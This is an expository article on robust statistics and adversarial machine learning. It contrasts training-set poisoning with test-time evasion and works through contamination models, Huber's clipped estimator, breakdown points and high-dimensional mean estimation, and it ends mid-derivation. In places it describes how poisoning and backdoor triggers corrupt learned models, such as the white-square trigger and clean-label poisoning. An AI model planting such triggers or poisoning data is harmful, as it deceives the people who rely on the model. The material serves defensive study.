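# Poisoned training data and perturbed test inputs: two kinds of robustness in statistical estimation

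## Where corruption can enter: the training sample or the test input

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample of data into a guess about some property of the distribution behind it, such as the average. A classifier is a rule that assigns a category to an input, and machine learning usually produces one by fitting it to labelled examples. Both can fail when the data differ from what the method assumes, and robustness is the ability to give a usable answer despite the difference. Robust statistics, which goes back to John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s, deals with samples that contain errors or forgeries. Most work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a trained model gets them wrong, deals with changes made after training.

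### From the clean distribution to the loss

Call P the clean distribution: the one the uncorrupted data come from, and the one the analyst wants to learn about. The steps run in this order:

clean distribution P → training sample X₁, …, Xₙ → estimate θ̂ → prediction f(x) for a new input x → loss

The analyst draws n independent observations from P, computes θ̂ from them and may then use θ̂ to build a prediction rule f. The rule receives a new input x but not its true answer y, and a loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures the prediction error. The clean error is the average loss over unaltered pairs (x, y) from P. Even without an attacker, some clean error remains because a finite sample never matches P exactly.

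An attacker who works through the data can break into this chain at two points: before the estimate, by tampering with the sample, or after it, by tampering with x. (Someone with access to the model's parameters or source code has further options, which are a matter for ordinary computer security as much as for statistics.)

Training-set poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a model learns from. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of such attacks, includes the case of Tay. Microsoft designed this chatbot to learn language from its users, but it learned offensive statements.

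In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters an input to a trained model so that the output is wrong. Vepakomma, in *Robustness in train and test time*, discusses a photograph of a hog that a neural network recognised with about 99.6 per cent confidence. Adding noise about one sixty-fourth the size of the picture made the network misclassify it, although a person could see no difference.

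A backdoor attack corrupts both the training data, to teach the model a behaviour, and the test input, to trigger it. For example, if some training pictures contain a small white square and are labelled "cat", the classifier may learn to label any picture with the square "cat", and it can still do well on pictures without it.

In natural distribution shift, the inputs a model receives in use come from a different distribution than its training data, but no attacker causes the difference. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of classifying tissue samples as normal or cancerous when hospitals differ in their imaging techniques. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls robustness to such shift "non-adversarial".

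Official texts also name poisoning and evasion separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. It describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. In the EU's AI Act, paragraph 5 of Article 15 calls for measures, "where appropriate", against both attacks on high-risk systems. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists manipulation of the training data set ("data poisoning") separately from inputs designed to cause a mistake ("adversarial examples or model evasion"). Paragraph 4 covers unintentional errors and faults. In July 2026 the European Union moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

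### Who moves first

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, argue that corrupted training samples and changed test inputs call for opposite attitudes. When the training sample is corrupted, the analyst makes the estimate afterwards and can try to undo the damage. A test input changes after the analyst has committed to an estimate, so the analyst can only hedge against the change in advance.

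A parcel is weighed five times, giving 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 kilograms, with an average of 10. If an attacker changes the 11 to 1,000, the average rises to 207.8. An analyst who suspects that one value is forged can look for the four that agree best, drop the 1,000 and report the average of the rest, 9.75.

Now suppose the same five numbers, including 1,000, are genuine, but any one of them might count for up to twice its share in later use. The analyst wants the single number with the smallest average squared distance in the worst such case. That number is 405.6, almost twice the plain average, because the large value adds the most error if it becomes more common. This precaution therefore moves the estimate towards the outlier, which the precaution against corrupted training data deletes.

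In symbols, with Q for a candidate distribution, z for a data point drawn from it and ℓ(θ, z) for the loss of θ at that point, Blanchet and colleagues motivate robust statistics by the problem

min over θ of min over Q of E_Q[ℓ(θ, z)],

where Q ranges over distributions that could plausibly have been the data before contamination. Distributionally robust optimization, the name for the hedging approach, replaces the inner minimum by a maximum, and Q then ranges over distributions that might turn up later. The min-min form is a motivation more than a recipe. Still, it gives a first reason to doubt that protection at one point of entry will carry over to the other.

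### Why estimation alone has no test input

In pure estimation, as with the parcel, the task ends with a number, so poisoning is the only possible attack. The University of Washington's *Introduction to robust statistics* (2025), a set of lecture notes, measures the error of an estimated mean μ̂ by its distance from the true mean, |μ̂ − μ|. Chao and Dobriban likewise compare an estimate computed from corrupted data with the parameter of the clean distribution. Neither measure involves a new input x. The attacker cannot change μ, which is a property of P, and has nothing left to alter once the analyst has reported 9.75.

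Evasion becomes possible when someone uses the estimate to predict. Suppose a fishery has estimated the average weights of two species at 4 and 6 kilograms and assigns each fish to the nearer average, so the boundary is at 5. It would correctly classify a fish of the heavier species that weighs 5.2 kilograms. But an attacker who can shift the reading by up to δ_test = 0.3 can lower it to 4.9, and the fishery will then assign the fish to the lighter species. The altered reading causes this error, which can occur even if both estimated averages are exact.

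The quantity to watch here is the robust loss. For one input it is

max over ‖d‖ ≤ δ_test of ℓ(f(x + d), y),

the loss after the worst permitted alteration d, and the analyst averages it over inputs from P. Setting δ_test to zero gives back the clean error. A single formal definition can also cover both attacks, with one budget for the sample and another for the test input.

### A few points changed a lot, or every point changed a little

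Attacks at either stage can also differ in how much the attacker may change. The University of Washington notes distinguish gross corruption, in which a fraction of the data points can become anything, from constrained corruption, in which every point may change, but only within some restriction. The forged 1,000 is gross corruption. A scale that reads half a kilogram too high produces constrained corruption, of the kind that *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) describes as "small but systematic perturbations of the entire original sample".

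Each has a distance that measures it, and both distances come from pairing points. Take two distributions P and Q and draw X and Y jointly, in any way that gives X the distribution P and Y the distribution Q. Mathematicians call such a joint draw a coupling. Total variation distance is the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling can achieve:

TV(P, Q) = min over couplings of Pr[X ≠ Y].

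For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the best coupling lets the two agree except on the surplus heads, so the distance is 0.1. The W∞ distance uses the same couplings but asks how far apart the partners lie:

W∞(P, Q) = min over couplings of the largest distance ‖X − Y‖ that occurs.

Total variation therefore measures what fraction of the points changed, and W∞ measures the farthest any point moved. The five weighings show that either can be large while the other is small. Changing the 11 to 1,000 alters one value in five, so the total variation is 0.2 and the W∞ distance is 989. Adding half a kilogram to every weighing leaves no value in common with the original list, so total variation reaches its maximum of 1, while W∞ is only 0.5.

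Much of the statistical literature uses relatives of W∞ that limit the average movement instead of the largest. Chao and Dobriban mostly work with W₂, which limits the root mean square distance. Under a limit of 1 on the plain average distance, an attacker may move every point by 1, or may move one point in a hundred by 100 and leave the rest alone. The second attack is close to gross corruption, and a limit of 1 on W∞ would rule it out.

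Each distance also limits how much an expected loss can change between P and Q. If the loss always lies between 0 and 1, the two expected losses differ by at most TV(P, Q), because only paired points that differ contribute to the difference. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of distance, they differ by at most L times W∞(P, Q), so a small radius doesn't guarantee a small change when L is large. In Vepakomma's rough calculation for the hog picture, the "hog" component made up about 1/25 of the length of the network's internal representation. Noise of relative size 1/64 can cancel that component once the network stretches differences by a factor of about 64/25, or roughly 2.5.

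These bounds are often useless against natural shift, so a model certified against faint noise may still fail on data from another hospital. Vepakomma points out that photographs of dogs in a forest and of dogs on a road differ in many pixels, so both kinds of distance are huge even though the dogs look the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model (a statement of what the attacker can do) that natural distribution shift does not imply.

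All four combinations of place and manner occur:

| | A few points or features, without limit | Every point or feature, slightly |
|---|---|---|
| **Training sample** | Forged records make up 1 per cent of a data set | A miscalibrated scanner shifts every training image |
| **Test input** | A pair of glasses changes one part of a face picture | Faint noise covers the whole picture |

Gross corruption of a test input can change the correct answer. If an attacker swaps a picture of a hog for a picture of a cat, "cat" is no longer a mistake. Even if every swapped input counts as an error, replacing 1 per cent of the inputs raises the error rate by at most one percentage point, however the model was trained. The more interesting attack drastically changes a small part of each input, so the attacker's budget is measured in pixels or words instead of whole data points. Vassilev and colleagues'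 list of well-known image recognition failures includes a system misidentifying people because they wore glasses.

Attackers can also face both limits at once. In clean-label poisoning, which *Wild Patterns Reloaded* covers at length, the attacker controls a share ε of the training data and alters those points only slightly, by at most δ_train each, so that their labels remain correct and a human checker sees nothing wrong.

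The choice of estimator depends on this distinction. A single forged weighing ruined the ordinary average, but the average is a good choice when every observation moves a little. For the centre of normally distributed data, Chao and Dobriban prove that no estimator has a smaller worst-case squared error than the average under W₂ shifts of any size. No estimator can remove a common bias of half a kilogram, because the shifted sample looks exactly like an uncorrupted sample from a heavier parcel.

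### How much the attacker sees

Gross corruption of a training sample comes in a weaker and a stronger version. In mixture contamination, which is Huber's model, each observation comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution R otherwise. The analyst receives independent draws from

(1 − ε)P + εR.

The attacker chooses R but cannot choose which observations to replace. In adaptive contamination, the attacker acts after the analyst's n observations have been drawn from P. Knowing which algorithm the analyst will run, the attacker inspects the whole sample, picks any εn of the points and replaces them with any values. In the MIT lecture notes *Robust Statistics*, Bahng and Zhang (2026) place no limit on this attacker's computing power and call the model a natural description of data poisoning.

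A thousand flips of a fair coin, with ε = 0.1, illustrate the difference. Under mixture contamination, the probability of heads is at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the analyst can expect at least 450 heads. An adaptive attacker who finds 500 heads in the list can turn 100 of them into tails, which leaves 400. The attacker can do more damage because he chooses which observations to delete, while a mixture replaces a random selection of genuine observations with false ones. Every mixture lies within total variation ε of P, but some distributions within that distance are not mixtures. For example, a coin with a 40 per cent chance of heads is within 0.1 of a fair one, but no mixture with ε = 0.1 produces it.

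The literature names these models inconsistently. Chao and Dobriban use "Huber ε-contamination" for the mixture, while Bahng and Zhang give "Huber contamination" as another name for the adaptive model. A theorem about one model does not automatically hold for the other, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

Bahng and Zhang rank adaptive contamination as the hardest model for the learner and the mixture as the easiest. They place the oblivious attacker, who decides about each observation without seeing the others, in between. For many tasks, a learner who can handle the oblivious attacker needs only a polynomially larger sample to handle the adaptive one. The idea is that working with a random subsample disrupts an attack planned around the full dataset. Bahng and Zhang leave the exact relations among the models open.

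Attackers under constrained corruption can be ranked similarly by strength. The weakest attacker in Chao and Dobriban's paper adds the same small constant to every observation. A stronger one changes the distribution of each observation independently of the others. The strongest coordinates its changes across the sample. For example, if it sees that the sample average is already slightly above the true value, it can push every observation further up, enlarging an error that arose by chance.

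Corruption in these models need not be malicious. Statisticians often assume that data follow a convenient family of distributions, such as the normal ones, when the true distribution is only close to that family. Bahng and Zhang show that an algorithm that withstands adaptive contamination also withstands this error, provided the true distribution lies within total variation ε of the family. The proof pairs each real observation with an imaginary one from the nearest member of the family. The two differ with probability at most ε, and the analyst can treat each difference as if an attacker had caused it. The number of differences varies by chance, but it exceeds 2εn only with a probability that shrinks exponentially in εn, so the argument requires a contamination budget about twice as large.

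What an analyst can learn depends on both the attacker's budget and what the analyst may assume about P. If P could be anything, the 1,000 among the weighings might be a genuine rare value, and no procedure could tell it from a forgery. The University of Washington notes give the general rule that nothing can be recovered without some structure in the uncorrupted data, and that stronger assumptions allow more accurate recovery but fit fewer real situations.

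## Estimating the centre of a list of measurements

Classical robust statistics developed around the problem of estimating a quantity from repeated measurements, each with a random error. The usual model assumes that the errors, in suitable units, follow the normal distribution N(0, 1), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The clean distribution P of the readings is then a bell curve centred on the unknown true value. If this model held exactly, the average of the readings would be the most precise estimate of that value.

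### What "robust" first meant

Statisticians first used the word "robustness" to describe tests. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, identifies a 1953 article by George Box as possibly the first to use it. Box applied the word to the ability of some standard tests to keep roughly their stated rate of false alarms when the data are not normal. He observed that tests for equal variances need not have this property, and ranked it above a test's power to detect real differences. He was thinking of ordinary non-normal data, not data altered by an attacker.

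In 1960 Tukey asked how such data affect the precision of an estimate. He compared two measures of spread. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and the mean deviation is the average distance from the mean. In large normal samples the mean deviation has an efficiency of 88 per cent, so it needs 100 readings to match the precision of the standard deviation with 88. Ronald Fisher had stressed this figure in 1920, in a dispute with the astronomer Arthur Eddington.

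Tukey then replaced a small share of the readings with draws from a normal distribution three times as wide, and the 88 per cent rose quickly. Kafadar reports that the mean deviation becomes more efficient than the standard deviation when only two readings in a thousand come from the wider distribution. Tukey put the threshold at 1.8 per cent, and Huber later corrected it to 0.18 per cent. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) write in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* that few statisticians had expected this result.

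The precision of the standard deviation depends on the average fourth power of the errors, and tripling an error multiplies its fourth power by 81. Tripling the errors in two readings out of a thousand therefore raises the average fourth power by 16 per cent, but the variance by only 1.6 per cent. Nobody would notice those two readings in a plot of the data. Tukey's decisive insight, according to Huber (2002) in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, was that seemingly negligible departures from a model can ruin a procedure that is optimal under it.

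Contamination affects estimates of the centre less. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, puts the efficiency of the average at about 70 per cent when a tenth of the readings come from the wide distribution. The median, the middle value of the sorted list, is more efficient at that level of contamination. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the readings at each end and averages the rest. With 6 per cent dropped at each end, its efficiency stays above about 95 per cent for any contamination from zero to a tenth.

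Such shares of wrong values are realistic. Hampel collected reports on engineering, industrial, medical and seismological data and concluded that 5 to 10 per cent wrong values were typical. One statistician described a set of about 3,000 data points as a rarity because he could find nothing wrong in it.

### Fifty bad readings in a thousand

Suppose the true value is 0, 950 of 1,000 readings are draws from N(0, 1), and an attacker has set the other 50 to 100. This is mixture contamination with ε = 0.05, except that the number of corrupted readings is fixed. The average moves to about 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the attacker had set those 50 readings to a million, the average would be about 50,000.

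The median depends only on which side of it the forged values fall. About 500 readings must lie below it, all of them from the 950 genuine ones. The median is therefore 0.066, the point with 500/950, or 52.6 per cent, of the bell curve's area to its left.

If the attacker instead starts with 1,000 genuine readings and replaces each of the lowest 50 with 100, the new median is the reading that was about 550th in the old list. Since 55 per cent of the bell curve lies to the left of 0.126, the median moves to about that value, almost twice as far as before with the same number of forged values.

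The extra damage comes from deleting low readings. A random set of 950 genuine readings has about 475 on each side of 0, and adding 50 high forgeries moves the middle up by 25 places. An attacker who overwrites low readings also removes 50 values from the lower side, which moves the middle up by another 25 places. Overwriting readings at random would not have this effect, because about half of the overwritten readings would lie above the centre.

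### Huber's clipped average

The average is precise on clean data, but a single forged reading can shift it by any amount. The median is much less sensitive to forged readings, but it needs about 1,570 clean, normally distributed readings to match the precision of an average of 1,000. Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964) found the best compromise between the two under specific assumptions.

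The average is the number T that minimises the sum of the squares (xᵢ − T)², and the median minimises the sum of the distances |xᵢ − T|. Huber allowed other functions ρ(xᵢ − T) in their place and called the results M-estimators. If ψ is the slope of ρ, then T solves

ψ(x₁ − T) + … + ψ(xₙ − T) = 0,

so ψ(x − T) is the pull of a reading x on the estimate. With the average, the pull grows in proportion to the distance. With the median, every reading pulls equally hard, however far away it lies.

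For a large sample of errors X from a distribution F that is symmetric around 0, the variance of T is about V(ψ, F)/n, where

V(ψ, F) = E_F[ψ(X)²] / (E_F[ψ′(X)])².

Huber treated the choice of ψ as a game. The statistician picks ψ to make V small. An opponent then picks F from the mixtures (1 − ε)N(0, 1) + εH, where H is symmetric, to make V large. If the statistician picks the average, the opponent can make V as large as he likes by spreading H widely.

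The solution is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone. With φ for the density of N(0, 1), the opponent's choice has the density

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,
f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)·exp(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k.

This is the least favourable distribution. It is normal in the middle and exponential in the tails, where it lies above the normal curve, and the surplus is the contamination. The statistician's choice is the clipped pull

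ψ₀(x) = x for |x| ≤ k, and ψ₀(x) = k or −k beyond.

Neither the statistician nor the opponent can do better by changing only their own choice. When the density f₀ is known, the maximum likelihood estimator has the smallest large-sample variance. Its pull, −f₀′/f₀, equals x in the middle and ±k in the tails, which is exactly ψ₀, so the statistician cannot improve on ψ₀. For the opponent, a contaminating reading beyond ±k adds the maximum, k², to the numerator of V and nothing to the denominator. All the contamination in f₀ already lies beyond ±k, so no other mixture makes V larger.

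The clipping constant k follows from the requirement that f₀ have total area 1. Writing Φ(k) for the share of the bell curve to the left of k, this gives

2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k = 1/(1 − ε).

The solution is k ≈ 1.95 for ε = 0.01, 1.40 for ε = 0.05 and 1.14 for ε = 0.1. The estimator approaches the average as ε shrinks to zero and k grows without limit, and it approaches the median as ε nears 1 and k shrinks to zero. For values of ε in between, T equals the average of the data after the analyst moves each reading more than k from T inward until it is k away.

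At ε = 0.05 the worst possible V is about 1.26 for the clipped estimator and 1.74 for the median. On clean data the clipped estimator's variance is about 5 per cent higher than the average's (V ≈ 1.05 against 1).

Huber wrote that he had expected the least favourable distribution to have much heavier tails. Clipping makes a reading at 100 no more harmful than one at 2, so the opponent loses nothing by keeping the contamination where genuine readings also occur.

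For poisoning, the theorem's weak point is its assumption that H is symmetric. A symmetric H makes the estimate noisier without pushing it to either side, but an attacker can set 50 readings to 100 without setting another 50 to −100. These one-sided forgeries move the clipped estimator with k = 1.40 to about 0.088, farther than they move the median.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Random noise in the median shrinks as the sample grows, but the shift of 0.066 caused by 5 per cent one-sided contamination does not. This shift exceeds the median's standard error once there are more than about 360 readings.

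No estimator can avoid this error. We can scale the density curves of N(−0.066, 1) and N(0.066, 1) down to an area of 0.95 each and take the higher of the two at every point. The resulting curve encloses an area of 1, so it is the density of a distribution, G. Since G is never below either scaled curve, it is a mixture of 95 per cent N(−0.066, 1) and 5 per cent something else, and also a mixture of 95 per cent N(0.066, 1) and 5 per cent something else. An analyst with data from G cannot tell which centre is the true one, however many readings arrive, and any single estimate is at least 0.066 away from one of them.

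In general the unavoidable error is the b that solves Φ(b) = 1/(2(1 − ε)). The *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) shows that this is also the largest shift that mixture contamination can cause in the median. The median is therefore the best possible estimator under this criterion, while Huber's clipped estimator is better when the criterion is variance under symmetric contamination. The result applies only to a single list of numbers, since taking a separate median for each coordinate works badly in many dimensions.

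Adaptive contamination raises the unavoidable error. The average of two normal curves centred at −0.126 and +0.126 lies within total variation distance 0.05 of each, so replacing about 5 per cent of the sample can make data from either centre look like data from the average. The median's error of 0.126 is therefore again the smallest that any estimator can guarantee. For small ε, the unavoidable error is about 1.25ε standard deviations under mixture contamination and 2.5ε under adaptive contamination.

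These figures assume that the clean data follow a bell curve. The University of Washington's *Lecture 2* (2025) gives an example where the analyst must estimate the mean knowing only that the clean variance is at most 1. In the first case, every clean reading is 0. In the second, 95 per cent are 0 and 5 per cent are genuine readings of 1/√0.05, or about 4.47, so the mean is √0.05, or about 0.22. An attacker in the first case can forge the high readings and produce the same data as the second. With only the variance bound, the unavoidable error is of order √ε, and a trimmed mean achieves that order.

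### Influence and breakdown

Hampel's doctoral thesis of 1968 supplied two measures that apply to almost any estimator. The influence function describes the effect of a tiny amount of contamination at a single value x. Write T(P) for the value the estimator settles on with unlimited data from P, and Δₓ for the distribution that always gives x. Then

IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)P + tΔₓ) − T(P)] / t.

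For errors centred at 0, the influence of a measurement x on the average is x, which has no upper limit. For an M-estimator, the influence is the pull ψ(x) divided by the average of ψ′, so clipping the pull also caps the influence. For the median of standard normal data, the influence is 1.25 for every x above the centre and −1.25 for every x below.

An extremely high reading influences the trimmed mean even though the analyst discards it, because it is removed in place of a genuine high reading, which then stays in the average. With 5 per cent trimming at each end, the influence function rises to 1.83 at the edge of the trimmed region and remains at that level however extreme the reading.

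The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far off. A single bad reading can do this to the average, so its breakdown point is effectively 0 in a large sample. The trimmed mean has a breakdown point equal to the share of readings trimmed at each end. If an analyst trims 50 readings from each end of a list of 1,000, 50 very large forged readings are all discarded, but a 51st stays among the 900 that are averaged, and the attacker can make it as large as he likes. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible for any estimator that shifts by the same constant when one is added to every reading.

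The table compares four estimators on the list of 1,000 readings with ε = 0.05. The shifts leave out random noise, and the clipped estimator assumes that the analyst knows the standard deviation of the genuine readings.

| | Shift: 950 genuine readings plus 50 at 100 | Shift: lowest 50 of 1,000 changed to 100 | Largest influence | Breakdown point | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
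| **Average** | 5.00 | 5.10 | unlimited | 0 | 100% |
| **Trimmed mean, 5% at each end** | 0.113 | 0.195 | 1.83 | 5% | 97% |
| **Clipped estimator, k = 1.40** | 0.088 | 0.167 | 1.67 | 50% | 96% |
| **Median** | 0.066 | 0.126 | 1.25 | 50% | 64% |

Multiplying the largest influence by ε approximates the shift under mixture contamination. This gives 0.063 for the median, close to the true 0.066, but 0.091 for the trimmed mean, well below the true 0.113. The *Short course on robust statistics* gives a rule of thumb that such approximations tend to be accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point. Five per cent contamination is a tenth of the median's breakdown point but equal to the trimmed mean's, which explains why the approximation is worse for the trimmed mean.

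An estimator with a high breakdown point can still be inaccurate. If 49 per cent of the readings are forged and all lie on one side, mixture contamination shifts the median by about two standard deviations, which is finite but too large for the estimate to be useful. In his 2002 article on Tukey, Huber wrote that uncritically demanding breakdown points near 50 per cent is as foolish as uncritically using procedures with breakdown points below 5 per cent.

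Hampel tested the estimators on a well-known set of real data, the differences in extra sleep that ten patients got from two drugs. Textbooks had used these figures for decades as an example of normally distributed data. Nine of the ten values lie between 0 and 2.4, and the tenth is 4.6. The average is 1.58, the median 1.30 and the 10 per cent trimmed mean 1.40, and Hampel attributed the differences between these estimates mainly to the 4.6. His 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 0.70 to 2.46 for the average and from 0.87 to 1.79 for a 20 per cent trimmed mean. The second interval is about half as wide, and calculating it did not require deciding whether the 4.6 was an error.

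### When the model is slightly wrong

In most laboratories, a model that is only approximately right is a more likely danger than an attacker. The pairing argument in Bahng and Zhang's notes extends protection against an attacker to this case, and Tukey's mixture gives a numerical example. Suppose the analyst assumes that errors come from P = N(0, 1), but 5 per cent of them come from a normal distribution three times as wide. The true distribution, Q, is the mixture of the two.

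The total variation distance between P and Q is about 0.024, which is below 0.05 because many draws from the wide distribution land where a draw from the narrow one could have landed. Therefore, about 24 of 1,000 real errors differ from their imaginary partners in a clean sample, as if an attacker had overwritten those 24 values.

Bahng and Zhang allow for chance by doubling the contamination budget, but the University of Washington notes show that any fixed percentage of slack is enough in a large sample. Here the number of contaminated measurements rarely exceeds 40, so an analyst using the median can rely on the guarantee for 4 per cent adaptive contamination, which limits the error to at most 0.10 plus random noise. This bound is pessimistic because Tukey's mixture is symmetric and does not shift the median.

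The reasoning for poisoned data also covers training data from a shifted distribution, as long as the shift is small in total variation distance. If a badly adjusted instrument adds 0.1 to every reading, the distance between N(0, 1) and N(0.1, 1) is about 0.04, so the 4 per cent guarantee applies again. If it adds 3, the distance is 0.87 and no guarantee holds, because more than half of the paired readings differ.

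Strictly, robustness to an attacker implies robustness to a wrong model, but not the reverse. The University of Washington notes nonetheless treat the two situations as essentially equivalent for nearly all results in the field. Tukey later drew a related distinction between "robustness", meaning insensitivity to small changes in the population, and "resistance", meaning insensitivity to small changes in the sample. According to Huber, a theorem of Hampel's makes the two equivalent for most practical purposes.

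### Small changes to every reading

Total variation handles rounding badly. If a scientist records readings to one decimal place, each moves by at most 0.05, yet almost every value changes and the total variation distance is 1. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, therefore measured closeness with the Prokhorov distance, which tolerates both kinds of error. It is the smallest r for which some pairing of X from P and Y from Q satisfies

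Pr[|X − Y| > r] ≤ r.

Two distributions at distance 0.05 can differ arbitrarily in 5 per cent of their points, as long as the other points move by no more than 0.05. The distance therefore sets the corruption share ε and the radius δ_train to the same number.

Hampel called an estimator robust if a small Prokhorov change in the data distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. The average is not robust in this sense, because a tiny fraction of distant readings can move it by any amount. The median is robust for normal data. If the standard deviation is 1, an attacker who replaces 5 per cent of the readings can shift the median by at most 0.126, and rounding that then moves every value by up to 0.05 can bring the total shift to about 0.18, plus random noise. But the median is not robust for data split evenly between −1 and 1, because changing a few readings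 can flip it from one value to the other.

Both parts of the Prokhorov distance describe changes to the sample, so Hampel's theory offers no protection against evasion.

The height of the influence function limits the harm from gross errors, and its slope measures how sensitive the estimator is to small movements in the readings. The median's influence function is low but jumps at the centre, where a slight movement carries a reading from one side to the other.

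*On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) builds a theory of poisoning on this slope. The attacker sees the whole sample and may change every reading, within a limit on the total change. In the simplest version, the root mean square of the changes may not exceed a budget η. The adversarial influence function is the largest change the attacker can cause in the estimate, divided by η, in the limit as η shrinks to zero. Altered pictures that fool neural networks partly motivated the paper, but its attacker changes the stored data before estimation, so this is training-set poisoning.

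For an M-estimator, the adversarial influence is the root mean square of the slopes ψ′(xᵢ − T) divided by their average. This ratio is at least 1, with equality when the slope is the same at every reading, as it is for the average. The average is therefore the safest estimator by this measure, although it is the most fragile under gross corruption. This agrees with Chao and Dobriban's theorem that no estimator has a smaller worst-case squared error than the average under W₂ shifts of normal data.

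The flat parts of the robust estimators make them more vulnerable to perturbed inputs. With clipping at 1.40, only about 84 per cent of normally distributed readings fall where the slope is not zero. The other 16 per cent are useless to the attacker, who concentrates his budget on the rest. The formulas give an adversarial influence of about 1.09 for this estimator and 1.05 for the 5 per cent trimmed mean. For the median of 1,000 readings it is about 22, because an attacker with a very small budget can use all of it on the two middle readings.

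An attacker with a larger budget can also shift the median more than the average. With η = 0.1, he can move the average of a large normal sample by at most 0.1, but the median by about 0.42. He does this by raising every reading between 0 and 0.42 (16 per cent of the sample) to 0.42. A limit of 0.1 on the change to each reading would rule out this attack.

Lai and Bayraktar then looked for the estimator with the smallest adversarial influence among those whose ordinary influence stays below a chosen cap. For normal data, the best ψ is steepest near the centre, flattens gradually and becomes constant in the tails. Huber's ψ₀ is also constant in the tails, but it flattens abruptly, at a sharp corner. A tighter cap on the harm from outliers leaves fewer estimators to choose from, so the smallest achievable harm from small changes to the whole sample can only stay the same or grow.

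## Estimating a mean in many dimensions

A data point is usually a list of many numbers, such as a patient's laboratory results or the brightness of each pixel in a picture. If the list has d numbers, the mean μ is a list of d averages. The error of an estimate μ̂ is the length ‖μ̂ − μ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the d coordinates. For d = 1, the median withstands poisoning of normal data as well as any estimator can. No equally simple answer exists for large d, and until 2016 nobody had a method that was both accurate and fast enough to use.

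### Forged points at an ordinary distance

Let d = 400, and let the clean distribution be N(μ, I), so that the coordinates vary independently around μ with standard deviation 1. Each coordinate adds 1 on average to the squared distance between a clean point and μ, so the distance is close to √400 = 20. More than 99 per cent of clean points lie between 18 and 22 from μ. Measured along any fixed line through μ, however, a clean point is typically only about 1 from μ.

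Suppose an analyst collects a million points in 400 dimensions, and an attacker with ε = 0.05 replaces 50,000 of them, picked at random, with the point μ + 20v, where v is a direction of length 1. The forgeries are no farther from the centre than the genuine points, although in one dimension a reading 20 standard deviations out would be plainly wrong. The genuine points lie in all directions, so their deviations cancel in the average, but the forgeries all deviate in the same direction and move the average by 0.05 × 20 = 1. Without an attacker, the random error would be about √(400/1,000,000) = 0.02.

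Bahng and Zhang use an attack of this kind to show why discarding points of unusual length does not help. The attack moves the average by ε√d, so with 40,000 coordinates an equally inconspicuous attack would move it by 10. The attacker can also evade a search for duplicates, which would expose 50,000 identical points, by displacing each point by 14.1 along v and by 14.1 in its own random direction perpendicular to v. Each point's length is still 20, and the average still moves by 0.7.

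Taking a separate median for each coordinate gives a slightly larger error than averaging. Let v be the diagonal direction, so that the forged point is μ + (1, 1, …, 1), only one standard deviation too high in every coordinate. The average is then off by 0.05 in each coordinate, and the median by 0.066, the same error it had in the list of 1,000 readings. Over 400 coordinates, the median's errors combine to 0.066 × √400, or about 1.3.

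Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) prove in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* that the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also grow like ε√d. In the example, the geometric median lands about 1.05 from μ. Every data point pulls on it with equal strength, and the genuine points are so far away on all sides that their pulls still nearly cancel when the estimate has moved some distance from μ.

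### The Tukey median

Tukey proposed a different generalisation of the median, which avoids the factor √d. Cut the data with a plane through a candidate point y and count the share of points on each side. The depth of y is the smallest share that any such plane can leave on one side:

depth(y) = min over directions v of Pr[⟨v, X⟩ ≥ ⟨v, y⟩],

where X is a random draw from the data and ⟨v, X⟩ is its coordinate along v. The Tukey median is the deepest point.

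In clean normal data, every plane through μ splits the points about evenly, so μ has a depth close to one half. Corrupting a share ε of the data lowers this depth by order ε. A point far from μ cannot be that deep, because the plane through it perpendicular to the line joining it to μ has too few clean points on its far side. The error of the Tukey median is therefore of order ε in any dimension, provided the sample is much larger than d/ε², which is 160,000 here. In the example, μ has depth 0.475, and apart from sampling noise, no point more than about 0.13 from μ is as deep.

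The deepest point is hard to find. A computer can check a single direction quickly, but the number of directions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with d, and even 2ᵈ is about 10¹²⁰ when d = 400. Diakonikolas and Kane (2023), in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, describe an estimator that takes a median along every direction in such a cover and then looks for a point consistent with all of them. It is as accurate as the Tukey median and just as impractical. Huber wrote of such estimators that "they break down by failing to give a timely answer". Computing a Tukey median exactly is NP-hard for arbitrary data, so an algorithm that stayed fast as d grows would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

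### How far apart two means can be

A faster method starts from a fact about variance. Let Z and Y be two random numbers with variance at most σ² each, and suppose that their distributions are within total variation distance ε of each other. Then

|E[Z] − E[Y]| ≤ 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε)).

To prove this, pair Z with Y so that they differ with probability at most ε, and write Δ for the difference between their means. Only pairs that differ contribute to Δ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

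Δ² ≤ ε · E[(Z − Y)²].

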